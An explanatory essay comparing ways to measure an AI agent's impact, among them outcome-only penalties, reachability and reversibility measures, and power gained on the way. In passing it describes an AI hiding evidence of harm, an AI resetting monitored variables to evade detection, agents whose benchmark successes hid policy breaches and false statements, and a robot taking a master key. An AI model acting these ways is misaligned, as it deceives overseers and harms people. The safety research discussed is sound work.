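# Lasting and Temporary Effects of an AI Agent: Subgoals, Final Goals and the Measurement of Impact

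## The view that only the final outcome counts

An AI agent changes the world through the result it aims at, through the steps it takes to get there, and through side effects, which it neither aims at nor needs. Some of these changes last, while others fade or are easy to undo. To discourage harmful changes, a designer can use an impact measure, a number for how much the agent changes the world, and subtract it from the agent's reward, the score that the agent tries to maximise. People disagree about which changes the measure should count. It could cover what remains at the end, what nobody can undo, or the power that the agent gains on the way, and some researchers argue that no formula can settle the question without information about human values.

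On the view that only the final outcome counts, an agent's impact is the difference between the world it leaves behind and the world as it would otherwise have been. An instrumental effect, a change the agent makes because it helps achieve a further goal, does not count if it is gone by the end. For example, a painter may carry the furniture out of a room and put it back in the evening. On this view, the painter's impact is the change in the colour of the walls.

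Penalizing every temporary change leads to odd results. Suppose a robot has to fetch parcels from the next room. It has to open a door to get there, and a glass pane leans against the wall on the shortest route. The designer subtracts 1 from the robot's reward for every minute the door is open and 5 for every minute the pane is broken. A careful robot that needs the door open for ten minutes loses 10. A careless robot that finishes in four minutes and breaks the pane in the last of them loses 4 + 5 = 9, so it ends up with more reward. If the designer raises both penalties to stop the breakage, the robot soon has no reason to open the door at all.

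Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a related problem in environments where ordinary actions such as moving about change a great deal. Either the agent does nothing, or the designer lowers the penalty so far that it no longer prevents real damage. They also make a distinction that this view requires. An agent should undo states that were only instrumental, such as the open door, and leave alone the results the task was meant to achieve.

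A penalty can preserve that distinction by measuring changes in distance instead of distance itself. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) prove in *All's Well That Ends Well* that such a penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel (2023) give the formula in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field. The penalty at each step is γ·d(next state) − d(present state), where d is the distance between the actual state and the baseline used for comparison, and γ is a discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later amounts count for less. Adding up the discounted penalties cancels the middle terms and leaves only γ to the power T times the distance at the final step T. Without discounting, the robot's penalty of 1 for opening the door is cancelled when it closes the door, but the penalty of 5 for the pane remains.

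### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had a much more powerful agent in mind, one for which a goal like "make paperclips" is dangerous because nothing in it tells the agent where to stop. Their proposal leaves the goal simple and subtracts a penalty for impact:

U = u − μR

In this proposal, u is the goal, R is the impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. The goal u should have an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much trouble, and R should have no upper limit, so that no gain on the goal can outweigh an enormous impact.

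The baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, the thought experiment sends the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If X means that the signal arrives and ¬X that it fails, the AI should act so that the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X.

An AI cannot leave the final outcome exactly unchanged, because every act rearranges some particles and the differences grow with time. Armstrong and Levinstein address this in two ways. First, they describe the world only by a very large number of coarse variables that are as unrelated as possible, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Second, they compare probabilities instead of actual outcomes.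 If an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then tips a very close election, the effect is large, but it should not count as high impact, because nobody could have predicted it from the breakfast and many other small events could have had the same effect.

If V stands for one complete reading of all the variables, the penalty is the largest gap that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any reading:

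R = max over V of | P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X) |

In the robot's case, suppose we measure only whether the door is closed and whether the pane is whole, both at nine in the evening. Without the robot, the chance that both are true is 0.97. With a robot that tidies up after itself, the chance is 0.95, so R is 0.02. With a robot that walks through the pane, the chance is 0.02, so R is 0.95. R does not depend on how long the door stood open at noon.

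With billions of variables, any single complete reading is extremely improbable whether the AI is on or off, so the largest gap in any one reading's probability could stay tiny even if the AI broke every pane in a city. The formula works as intended only if it compares groups of readings, such as all those with a broken pane, though Armstrong and Levinstein allow that softer versions of it might work. The formula also doesn't specify when to read the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein warn against relying on a late reading, because an AI that had gained control of the world could set every variable back to its expected value. They want to use the variables to detect such an AI before it starts making sweeping changes. Their measure therefore fits the outcome-only view only to the extent that the designer chooses to read the variables late.

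One of their alternatives does commit itself to a date. It treats an effect as small if nobody can detect it afterwards. Take a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on, and feed a very able reasoner randomly chosen pieces of data from it until the evidence favours "the AI was on" over "the AI was off", or the reverse, by more than ten to one. An AI that has remade the world gives itself away after a few pieces, while one that made breakfast may need nearly all of them. (The fraction of data needed grows as the impact shrinks, so a designer would have to turn it round before using it as a penalty.)

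A low-impact AI that changes nothing is useless. Armstrong and Levinstein first consider lowering μ, the weight on the impact penalty, step by step until the AI does something, but they worry that a single step might take it from doing nothing to being dangerous, with no safe range between. They prefer to exempt the intended effect explicitly from the penalty, and they give several ways to do so. This is feasible because people can describe what they want far more easily than everything they want to avoid.

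- The designer exempts the AI's message. A backup device sends a random message if the AI is off, and the comparison runs between worlds in which the same message went out. This blocks every route of influence except the message, whose content may still be dangerous.
- The designer exempts success. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random pick replaces it if it is off. The comparison then runs between worlds in which the recommended stock did best. That had a one in a thousand chance of happening anyway, so the AI may raise the odds of a result that could have come about without it.
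- Two AIs each supply half of the effect. To aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one computes the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so a correct coordinate has little impact, and yet both coordinates arrive. The trick fails if either AI can look round and see that the other is running.

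The essay *low impact versus low side effects* explains why the do-nothing baseline matters. A designer could instead penalise the AI for distance from a specified good world, say one with no cancer and no terrible side effects. But the AI may be unable to get close to such a world, and it will then trade one shortfall against another in ways nobody chose.

### Scoring the agent on its next task

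Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reach a similar conclusion without a list of variables. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do another task in the same surroundings. A robot that has broken a vase cannot later put flowers in it. So the agent gets an extra reward for leaving the world in a state from which it could do well at later tasks.

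In the basic version, the algorithm does the following at every time step of the current task.

1. It supposes that the task stops here and a new one begins, with the world exactly as the agent has left it.
2. It draws the new task at random. Each possible state of the world is equally likely to be the new goal.
3. It scores the agent γⁿ for that goal, where n is the number of steps the best course of action would need to get there. A goal already reached scores 1, and an unreachable goal scores 0.
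4. It averages over many draws and multiplies by β, the importance of future tasks, which Krakovna and colleagues set as high as they can without stopping the agent from doing its present job.
5. It multiplies by 1 if the task really does end at this step, and otherwise by 1 − γ, and adds the result to the ordinary reward.

γ can be read as the probability that the task continues for another step, so 1 − γ is the probability that it ends at the current state. Each intermediate state is weighted in proportion to 1 − γ. With ordinary discounting included, the weights of all the states in an episode add up to 1, and the final state of a T-step task has weight γ^T. At γ = 0.99, the value used in the exact experiments, the final state of a twenty-step task carries about 82% of the weight. The method therefore depends mainly on the final outcome in short tasks, and less so in long ones.

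A numerical example with the robot shows what happens to the door. It counts only the door and the pane, and assumes that each change takes one step, that nobody can mend the pane, and that γ is 0.9. There are four possible next goals, and the table gives the average score (before multiplying by β) for three ways the task might end.

| State at the end of the task | Basic version | Version with a baseline |
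|---|---|---|
| Door closed, pane whole | 0.9025 | 0.9025 |
| Door open, pane whole | 0.9025 | 0.855 |
| Door closed, pane broken | 0.475 | 0.4275 |

In both versions, a door that the robot has opened and closed again scores the same as a door it never touched, because the next task starts from the same place. In the basic version, a door left open also gets the full score, because it makes some next tasks slower and others quicker, and in this example the two effects cancel out.

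Krakovna and colleagues added the baseline for a different reason, which was to remove an incentive to interfere. In their Sushi environment, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. No future task can use the dish once it is eaten, so the basic agent takes it off the belt. The baseline is a second, imaginary agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents set off for the randomly drawn goal, and whichever arrives first has to wait for the other. The score becomes γ raised to the larger of the two step counts, so the agent gets no credit for being better placed than if it had done nothing, and no penalty for goals that were going to become unreachable anyway. Since the tasks that an open door speeds up no longer earn credit, the robot now loses 0.0475 for leaving the door open and ten times as much for breaking a pane.

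Leaving the door open causes a small loss even if the robot closes it before the task ends. If the door is open for three steps and the robot closes it at the fourth and last, the loss is about 0.012β. If the robot instead ends the task a step earlier with the door still open, the loss is about 0.043β. But closing the door delays the task reward. If that reward is 1 and arrives at the end, the extra step is worthwhile only when β is above roughly 2.3. With a lower β, the robot gives the next task too little weight and leaves the door open.

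Leaving a door open matters more if it has further consequences. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent goes out to the shop, and if it does not shut the front door behind it, the wind knocks over a vase. The imaginary agent never left the house, so its vase is whole, and the comparison gives the real agent a reason to close the door. The same comparison can also lead an agent to undo the result it was sent to produce, a problem known as offsetting. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a post by Krakovna under her forum name, proposes to counter offsetting by rewarding every state in which the task remains done. As with Armstrong and Levinstein's exemptions, the designer specifies the wanted effect and the measure covers the rest.

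The tests used gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. With exact calculation and a baseline, the agent left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in the three environments small enough for the exact method. Without the baseline, it interfered with the sushi in every episode. Larger environments require a learned approximation, which did worse. It caused 0.12 side effects per episode in the vase environment and 1.04 in a puzzle with three boxes, where an agent with no extra reward caused 3. These results are decent evidence that the method creates the intended incentives. No person in these environments can feel anything, so the tests don't show what the method would do about harm to people.

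### Harm that is over before the measurement

Suppose the robot pins someone against the door frame as it squeezes past, which hurts but causes no injury. Or suppose the parcel is behind an electric lock, and the robot cuts the building's power for an hour and then restores it. Or suppose it sounds the fire alarm to clear the corridor, then announces that there was no fire. By evening the door is closed, the pane is intact and the power is on. Measuring Armstrong and Levinstein's variables at nine o'clock would show almost no effect, and a randomly chosen next task would go as well as it would have otherwise.

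The small weight that the future-tasks method gives to passing states does not help much. Suppose the power supply replaces the door in the example above, each step lasts a minute, the whole task lasts a hundred minutes, and γ is 0.99. The penalty for an hour's outage in the middle is then about 0.002β, compared with about 0.5β for a pane that breaks at the start. The penalty for the outage is small because one flick of a switch would end it, but this does not help the person stuck in the lift. The method counts the hour only as a slight delay to future tasks, and it hardly counts the pain in the door frame even as a delay.

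The undetectability measure has the same problem more severely. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record, and who therefore very likely had a low impact. That seems right as a claim about the world today, but the Londoner may have been hungry for years, and starving them would have been wrong even if no evidence of it survived. Penalising an AI for effects that people can later detect also gives it some reason to remove the evidence of a harm it has done.

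A weaker, practical version of the worry applies to current AI agents, since many benchmarks score them on the state they leave behind. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop, then examined the transcripts of the runs that the benchmark had marked as successes. Depending on the model and domain, 27 to 78% of those runs contained a violation, such as a breach of company policy or a false statement about it. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score on a related benchmark had at least one procedural violation.

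These figures show that a correct final state can hide many violations, but they do not count temporary harms. The most common violation in *Willful Disobedience* is that the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which breaks the protocol but harms nobody. Some of the violations that Cao and colleagues found have lasting effects that are missing from the company's database, such as a customer leaving with a wrong idea of the refund rules. A better list of variables would include those effects. Cao and colleagues also used GPT-5 as the judge, including of its own runs, though they checked 131 cases by hand.

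### What the replies give up

A defender of the view can answer that the description of the evening's state was incomplete. At nine o'clock the people in the corridor still remember the alarm, and their memories are part of the world just as the door is. The view can include these memories without being revised, and they account for much of the fright. They account for less of the pain, because the memory of a painful minute is a poor measure of how bad it was. They don't account at all for harm to someone who forgets it or who dies soon afterwards of another cause.

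So the defender may go further and include the history in the state, a move with precedent in economics. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that a person's preferences can reasonably depend on how a choice came about, including who made it. Qizilbash (2021), in *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach*, explains the distinction that Sen's work relies on, between "culmination" outcomes, which leave out the process, and "comprehensive" outcomes, which include it. A hunger striker and a famine victim may be equally undernourished, but most people would deny that they are in the same situation. Whether a theory counts as judging by outcomes alone depends on which kind of outcome one means. The step is also formally easy, because one can always extend the description of a state to include the last action, as Lindner and colleagues note.

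But if the state includes history, no earlier state can ever be restored. If the robot's world also records whether anyone has ever opened the door, it has six possible states, and a robot that has opened the door can no longer reach the two in which the door was never opened. Under the baseline version of the future-tasks method, opening and closing the door used to carry no penalty at the end. The penalty is now 0.32, about 70% of the 0.45 for breaking the pane. The view thus loses its whole appeal, which was that it exempted means that are later cleared away. To restore the exemption, the designer has to specify which histories count, for example past pain but not past door openings. That requires a judgement about what matters to people, which a general measure of impact was supposed to make unnecessary.

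The other reply keeps the measure as it is and adds separate limits on conduct. The agent must not hurt anyone or raise false alarms, and within those limits only the outcome counts. Cao and colleagues do something like this. They reject any success that fails one of six checks, however good the final state is. The share of tasks that a model completes properly in all four of its attempts then falls sharply, to between 2 and 24%, and the ranking of the models changes.

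Limits of this kind seem more workable, and most employers treat their staff much the same way. But accepting them means accepting that the final outcome is not all that counts, since an agent that may not hurt people on the way to a good result is bound by a rule about something other than the result. Someone also has to write the rules. The airline and the shop had detailed policies to check against, whereas Krakovna and colleagues turned to a general measure because lists of prohibitions are usually incomplete and more capable systems get better at finding the gaps. A pass-or-fail rule also treats a minute without power and a day without it as the same breach, unless its author distinguishes between them.

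## The view that what counts is whether an effect can be undone

On another view, an effect counts if nobody can undo it, no matter when it is measured. A door that is open at nine in the evening counts for little or nothing, because anyone can close it, while a broken pane that nobody can mend counts in full. The same test applies to means and ends, so the robot may open the door on the way to the parcel and may also leave it open afterwards.

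People usually hold this view because agents and the people who instruct them make mistakes, and often discover them only after the agent has acted. They can then correct the effect only if it is reversible.

### What it is worth to be able to correct a mistake

Economists made this reasoning precise in the 1970s, for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to preserve or develop a natural area when development is permanent and its later benefits are uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. All three concluded that a planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their average will take the permanent step too often, even if the planner does not dislike risk.

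Suppose an action brings either +4 in each of two periods or −6 in each, with equal chance, and we learn which after the first period. Doing nothing brings 0.

| | Good case | Bad case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is permanent | 4 + 4 = 8 | −6 − 6 = −12 | −2 |
| We can undo it free of charge | 4 + 4 = 8 | −6 + 0 = −6 | +1 |
| We can undo it at a cost c | 4 + 4 = 8 | −6 − c | 1 − c/2 |

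The permanent action is a bad bet, but the reversible one is worth taking as long as undoing it subtracts less than 2 from the payoff. The odds and payoffs are the same in each row, but when the action is reversible, we can keep the good case and drop the bad one in the second period. In the bad case, we lose 6 in the first period whether or not the action is reversible.

The best choice also depends on how we learn whether the action is good. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information arrives with time, whether or not anyone acts. Then the best plan is to do nothing in the first period and act in the second only if the news is good, which is worth half of 4, or +2. Acting at once with the ability to undo it is worth only +1. But if we can find out whether the action is good only by trying it, we learn nothing by waiting, and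 the reversible trial is the best choice.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula for what a planner gains by keeping the choice open. If A is the second-period benefit with the action in place and P the benefit without it, then

option value = E[max(A, P)] − max(E[A], E[P])

where E stands for the average over the possible cases. The first term belongs to someone who learns the facts and then chooses, the second to someone who chooses now on the basis of averages. In the example the first is 2 and the second is 0, so the option value is 2. It can never be negative, because a person who chooses after learning can always make the choice that they would have made before. Fisher shows that the same formula gives the value of being able to postpone an investment, such as building a factory, in the theory of the economists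 Dixit and Pindyck.

In this example the planner who works with averages also refuses the permanent action, so the option value does not change the decision. But suppose the good case brings +7 instead of +4. The average is then +0.5 per period, and that planner acts at once for a total of +1. Waiting a period and then acting only in the good case is worth +3.5. If the planner can undo the action without loss, acting at once is worth +4, and it remains better than waiting as long as undoing loses less than 1. Reversibility therefore also makes it safe to start early.

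An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis notes that the argument requires an opportunity to learn more, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. It adds that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage the policy prevents, for example when the money is spent on equipment with only one use. The formula also assumes that doing nothing leaves both choices open, which is false if a fire is spreading behind the door. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

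So there is a good general reason to prefer reversible actions, but its strength depends on payoffs, probabilities and prospects of learning that an agent's designer seldom knows. The measures designed for AI agents leave these out and are based only on how hard it would be to return to the earlier state.

### Measuring how much is still within reach

The main measure of this kind comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which they revised in 2019. They define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

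R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount that applies to each step. As in the future-tasks method, a state the agent is already in scores 1, and one it can never reach scores 0. With γ = 0.9, a state one step away scores 0.9 and a state two steps away scores 0.81. With γ = 1, the number of steps makes no difference, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y from x.

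From this they build two deviation measures, which are ways of calculating how far the present state is from the baseline. The first is *unreachability*, which looks at one state only, the baseline:

unreachability = 1 − R(present state; baseline)

The second is *relative reachability*, which looks at every state s that the world could be in and asks how much harder it has become to reach:

relative reachability = average over all s of max( R(baseline; s) − R(present state; s), 0 )

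For the robot, the baseline is the starting state. The four states and the other assumptions, including γ = 0.9, are the same as in the future-tasks example. The table lists every term.

| State s | R from the start | R with the door open | Loss | R with the pane broken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door closed, pane whole | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Door open, pane whole | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
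| Door closed, pane broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| Door open, pane broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

For the open door, relative reachability is (0.1 + 0 + 0.09 + 0) / 4 = 0.0475. For the broken pane it is (1 + 0.9 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.475.

Without discounting (γ = 1), every state the robot can reach scores 1. An open door leaves all four states reachable, so its penalty is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0. A broken pane makes two of the four states unreachable, so its penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. The undiscounted version is the pure form of the view because it ignores every effect the agent could undo, however long that would take.

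The discounted figures equal the end-of-task losses under the baseline version of the future-tasks method, because both compare the same reachabilities. However, the future-tasks method puts most of its weight on the end of a short task, whereas Krakovna and colleagues subtract relative reachability, multiplied by a weight β, from the agent's reward at every step.

With a penalty at every step, the careful robot from the first example still does better than the careless one, but only if it doesn't take too long. It keeps the door open for ten minutes, while the careless one finishes in four and breaks the pane in the last minute. If a step is a minute, the careful robot loses 10 × 0.0475 = 0.475 and the careless one loses 3 × 0.0475 + 0.475 = 0.6175 (both multiplied by β). If the careful robot needed the door open for fourteen minutes, it would lose 0.665, and the careless one would again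 do better. Without discounting, the careful robot always does better, because it loses nothing however long it takes and the careless one loses 0.5.

The agent faces this penalty instead of a ban because some tasks require permanent changes. In an example from the same paper, an agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a rule that it must always be able to return to the starting state would forbid omelettes, no matter how much anyone wanted one. With a well-chosen β, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the small gain from walking through a pane does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. The option-value argument does not show how to choose β.

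Relative reachability also considers only time when measuring how hard an effect is to undo. In the two-period example, the cost c decided whether a reversible action was worth taking. But as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge, relative reachability counts a state as easy to reach if the agent can get there in one step, even if that step brings a large loss of reward. If the robot could replace the pane in a minute by spending the whole year's maintenance budget, the measure would treat the breakage as hardly worse than an open door.

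Replacing the pane also raises the question of what counts as returning to the starting state, since the new pane is not the old one. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues address this case with a version of reachability that gives partial credit for reaching states similar to the target. The credit is e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the two states. If the state with the new pane is at a distance of 0.1 from the starting state, the credit is about 0.905, and the undiscounted unreachability of the start falls from 1 to about 0.095. But the designer has to supply the distance, and so decide how much it matters that the pane is a different one.

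### One broken pane or a hundred

Unreachability is simpler than relative reachability, since it needs a comparison with only one state. But it takes its highest value as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. The penalty is 1 whether the robot breaks one pane or a hundred, because the start is out of reach either way. So once the robot has broken a pane by accident, or if its task requires some permanent change, the penalty gives it no reason to be careful with anything else.

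Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in the Box environment, a small grid from a 2017 suite of safety tests. A box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move, so without an impact penalty it takes the short path.

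Unreachability gives both paths the full penalty, because the agent cannot return to the exact starting state after either one. Even when it pushes the box right and then back, it ends up on the other side of the box. Relative reachability gives a higher penalty for the corner, because every state in which the box is somewhere else becomes unreachable.

The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts, taking random actions less and less often during the first 9,000. The researchers ran each combination of deviation measure and baseline with 20 random seeds, using the best of eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for each combination. Scores ranged from 0 for the corner path to 1 for the safe path. With every baseline, unreachability scored 0, while relative reachability and attainable utility, a measure based on how well the agent could achieve various goals, scored close to 1.

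This is convincing evidence against unreachability, since it failed even with the most favourable β. The evidence for relative reachability is weaker because the researchers chose β using a performance score that already contained the right answer, which the designer of a real agent would not have. They also built or chose the environments to show particular faults.

Relative reachability has a milder form of the same weakness. Suppose there are many panes, each either whole or broken, and no discounting. Breaking one pane puts half of all the combinations out of reach, and breaking a second puts half of the remainder out of reach, so the penalties for one, two and three broken panes are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The tenth pane adds less than 0.001. The penalty for a hundred broken panes is well above the penalty for one but almost the same as the penalty for ten, so a robot that has already broken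 several has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care much more about being able to reach some states than others. Suitable weights might solve this problem too, but then the measure would no longer be independent of what people want.

The exact calculation is also hard to carry out, because it requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other. A door and twenty panes give about two million states and more than four trillion pairs, so anything larger than a toy example needs an estimate.

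### Learning which steps are irreversible

One way to estimate reachability is to let the agent practise returning to its starting state. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) proposed this for robots that learn by trial and error, before relative reachability existed. Such a robot needs someone to put everything back after each attempt, which takes up much of a researcher's time. The paper's agent learns a forward policy that does the task, together with a reset policy that returns things to how they were at the start.

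1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy estimates how well it could restore the start if the robot took that action. In the simplest case this estimate is the probability that the reset would succeed.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over at once. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort.
4. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the robot asks a person for a "hard" reset.

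A robot trained this way would open the door, because it has learned to close it, but would stop in front of the pane.

In a small gridworld with squares that the agent could not leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78%, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task. In a task where a simulated arm had to push a puck without knocking it out of reach, the method learned somewhat more slowly than the usual method but eventually earned the same reward with half the hard resets. When a simulated running robot had to stay on a cliff, the method needed about a tenth of the hard resets and ended with a higher reward, partly because the robot spent less time lying at the bottom.

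The method has two weaknesses as a guard against irreversible effects. The agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one, so it loses the first few panes. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, as Eysenbach and colleagues admit. A broken wine glass counts the same as a block pushed off the table, and unreachability has the same fault. All their experiments were in simulation, where the program can read the exact state. A real robot has to judge from its sensors whether everything is back in place, and would count a pane with a hairline crack as restored if its camera could not detect the crack.

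Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, detect irreversibility from the order of events. They record an agent acting at random and train a neural network to assign each state a number, h, that rises as much as possible on average from one moment to the next. A second term in the training objective keeps the numbers from growing without limit. A random agent opens a door about as often as it closes it, so training does not favor a higher number for the open door. Broken panes never mend, so states with more of them get higher numbers. The penalty is then the rise in h from one state to the next, and a fall in h is not penalized.

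In a 7 × 7 grid with vases that vanished when the agent walked into them, h stayed level as the agent moved about, but jumped by roughly the same amount each time the agent destroyed a vase. A tenth vase therefore adds about as much to h as the first, which is an advantage over relative reachability. Rahaman and colleagues write that a hundred broken vases score about a hundred times as much as one, though a grid of 49 squares is too small to test that. The method also worked in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. There, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

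But the result depends on who generates the data. If the network were trained on data from a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, it might learn that broken vases come before whole ones. Rahaman and colleagues use random actions to avoid this, but an agent that acts at random in an office will scatter the papers and almost never stack them again. Scattering papers will therefore look irreversible, although a person could tidy them up in five minutes. Because the measure reflects what a random agent is unlikely to undo, it is only a rough guide to whether an effect is irreversible.

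Two other tests showed further limits. When a simulated car moved without friction, its motion looked the same forwards and backwards, and h contained no useful information. When the researchers added a clock to the state, h partly followed the clock, so every step appeared slightly irreversible, though the jumps for the vases mostly remained visible. A state that includes its own history causes the same difficulty.

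### Undoing the actions of software agents

Agents based on language models now change files, databases and bookings through software tools, and researchers have begun to sort these tools by whether someone can undo their effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for with some loss, and those it cannot compensate for. The paper argues that a better model cannot make an action easier to reverse once the agent has taken it. Only the designers can do that, by adding ways to cancel or by moving the irreversible steps to the end of the task. In the two-period example, moving a permanent step to the end corresponds to waiting for the news before acting.

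In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that blocks irreversible actions. For each tool, a person writes down in advance which other tool reverses it and how completely. An exact inverse can score up to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an effect on the outside world that nobody can take back scores 0. When the agent proposes an action, the gate searches for a sequence of steps that would undo it, gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, and blocks the action if that score is below 0.8.

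They tested the gate with six models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline, shop and telecom company, with 150 runs for each combination of model and company. The average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. On the shop tasks, the two stronger models lost more than 0.2.

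A likely reason for the losses is that customers often want something permanent, though Kang and colleagues did not establish the cause. The gate bans irreversible steps instead of penalising them, so the customer's wish cannot outweigh the irreversibility, and the gate would refuse to make the omelette. Scoring by the weakest step also has the same fault as unreachability, because a plan with one irreversible step scores the same as a plan with twenty. The reward counts completed tasks, so the experiment measures how much the gate reduces task completion but not how much harm it prevents.

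These scores depend on somebody's belief that an undo function works. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested that belief for a few tools. They count an effect as fully restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. They then had a program make changes and reverse them.

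Undoing an effect can destroy another person's work. Suppose an agent edits a file, a colleague later edits another paragraph, and the agent then undoes its own edit by restoring a saved copy. In all four versions of this test, the colleague's work was lost. Merging the two sets of changes instead removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, but when both had changed the same line, this method left the conflict for a person to resolve. A database test had a similar result. The program created a table, another user added a row, and deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, without the row. With the starting state as the baseline, unreachability and relative reachability would both be zero at that point, even though undoing the change had deleted the other user's row.

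Whether an action is reversible also depends on details that are not clear from the tool's name. In the browser versions tested, reopening a closed tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims and used artificial files on their own machines, so the results do not show how often undo functions fail in general, but they do show that an agent cannot rely on a fixed list of reversible actions.

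Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools. In their draft labels, 203 of the tools change something, 115 of them irreversibly. The labels are uncertain. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed, and the reviewed label matched the draft in only 75 cases. In most of the others, the reviewer rated the tool's effects as harder to undo than the draft had.

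They then took 1,209 ordinary runs that a model had produced earlier and counted how often an agent would have asked for permission if it had to ask before every action it could not simply undo. It would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a cruder rule that separates only reading from writing. The first rule also covers some risks of leaking data. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. In this sample, sorting actions by reversibility spared the user almost no interruptions, although in principle it should let an agent work undisturbed on whatever the user can put right.

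### Irreversible trifles and reversible harm

Many irreversible effects do not matter. Suppose the robot's world contains a match instead of a pane. Burning the match puts half of the four states out of reach, so its undiscounted relative reachability is 0.5, the same as for breaking the pane. Burning the only copy of a manuscript would also score 0.5. The formula counts states, and the number of states depends on how the designer has described the world. Whether an effect counts as undone can also depend on what people care about, since a refilled bucket of water is as good as the original only if there was nothing special in the water.

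A defender can reply that this is cautious. If we don't know which permanent losses will turn out to matter, it makes sense to penalize all of them and let the task reward outweigh the penalty when a loss is worth it. This is a fair reply when permanent effects are rare. But an agent that cooks, prints or posts letters causes them all the time, and if the designer lowers β until the agent can do its work, the penalty for the manuscript falls along with the penalty for the match.

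The opposite error, penalising a harmful temporary effect too little, is more serious. In the earlier example, an hour-long power cut in the middle of a hundred-minute task leaves someone stuck in a lift. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty is zero throughout. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty every minute, the total for the power cut is about 0.3β, compared with about 50β for a pane that breaks at the start. Applying the penalty at every step therefore does little to discourage the agent from causing the power cut.

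The option-value argument also doesn't justify ignoring such harm. It supports an extra penalty for permanent effects, beyond the penalty for whatever harm they do while they last, but it doesn't show that temporary effects are harmless. In the two-period example, the reversible action is worth +1 after subtracting an average loss of 1 in the first period, and a measure that sets every reversible effect to zero omits that loss.

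## The view that power gained on the way counts most

A reversible action that hurts nobody can still be dangerous. Suppose the robot borrows the caretaker's master key to fetch a parcel from a locked room and returns the key an hour later. Nothing in the building has lastingly changed, but on the view that power counts most, that hour still matters because the robot could have entered any room, and only its own choices kept it out of the others.

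Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Getting the master key was only a subgoal, which the robot pursued because it helped with another goal. But the key is useful for many final goals, the goals that an agent pursues for their own sake. It would help a robot whether it was sent to water the plants, count the chairs or steal the petty cash.

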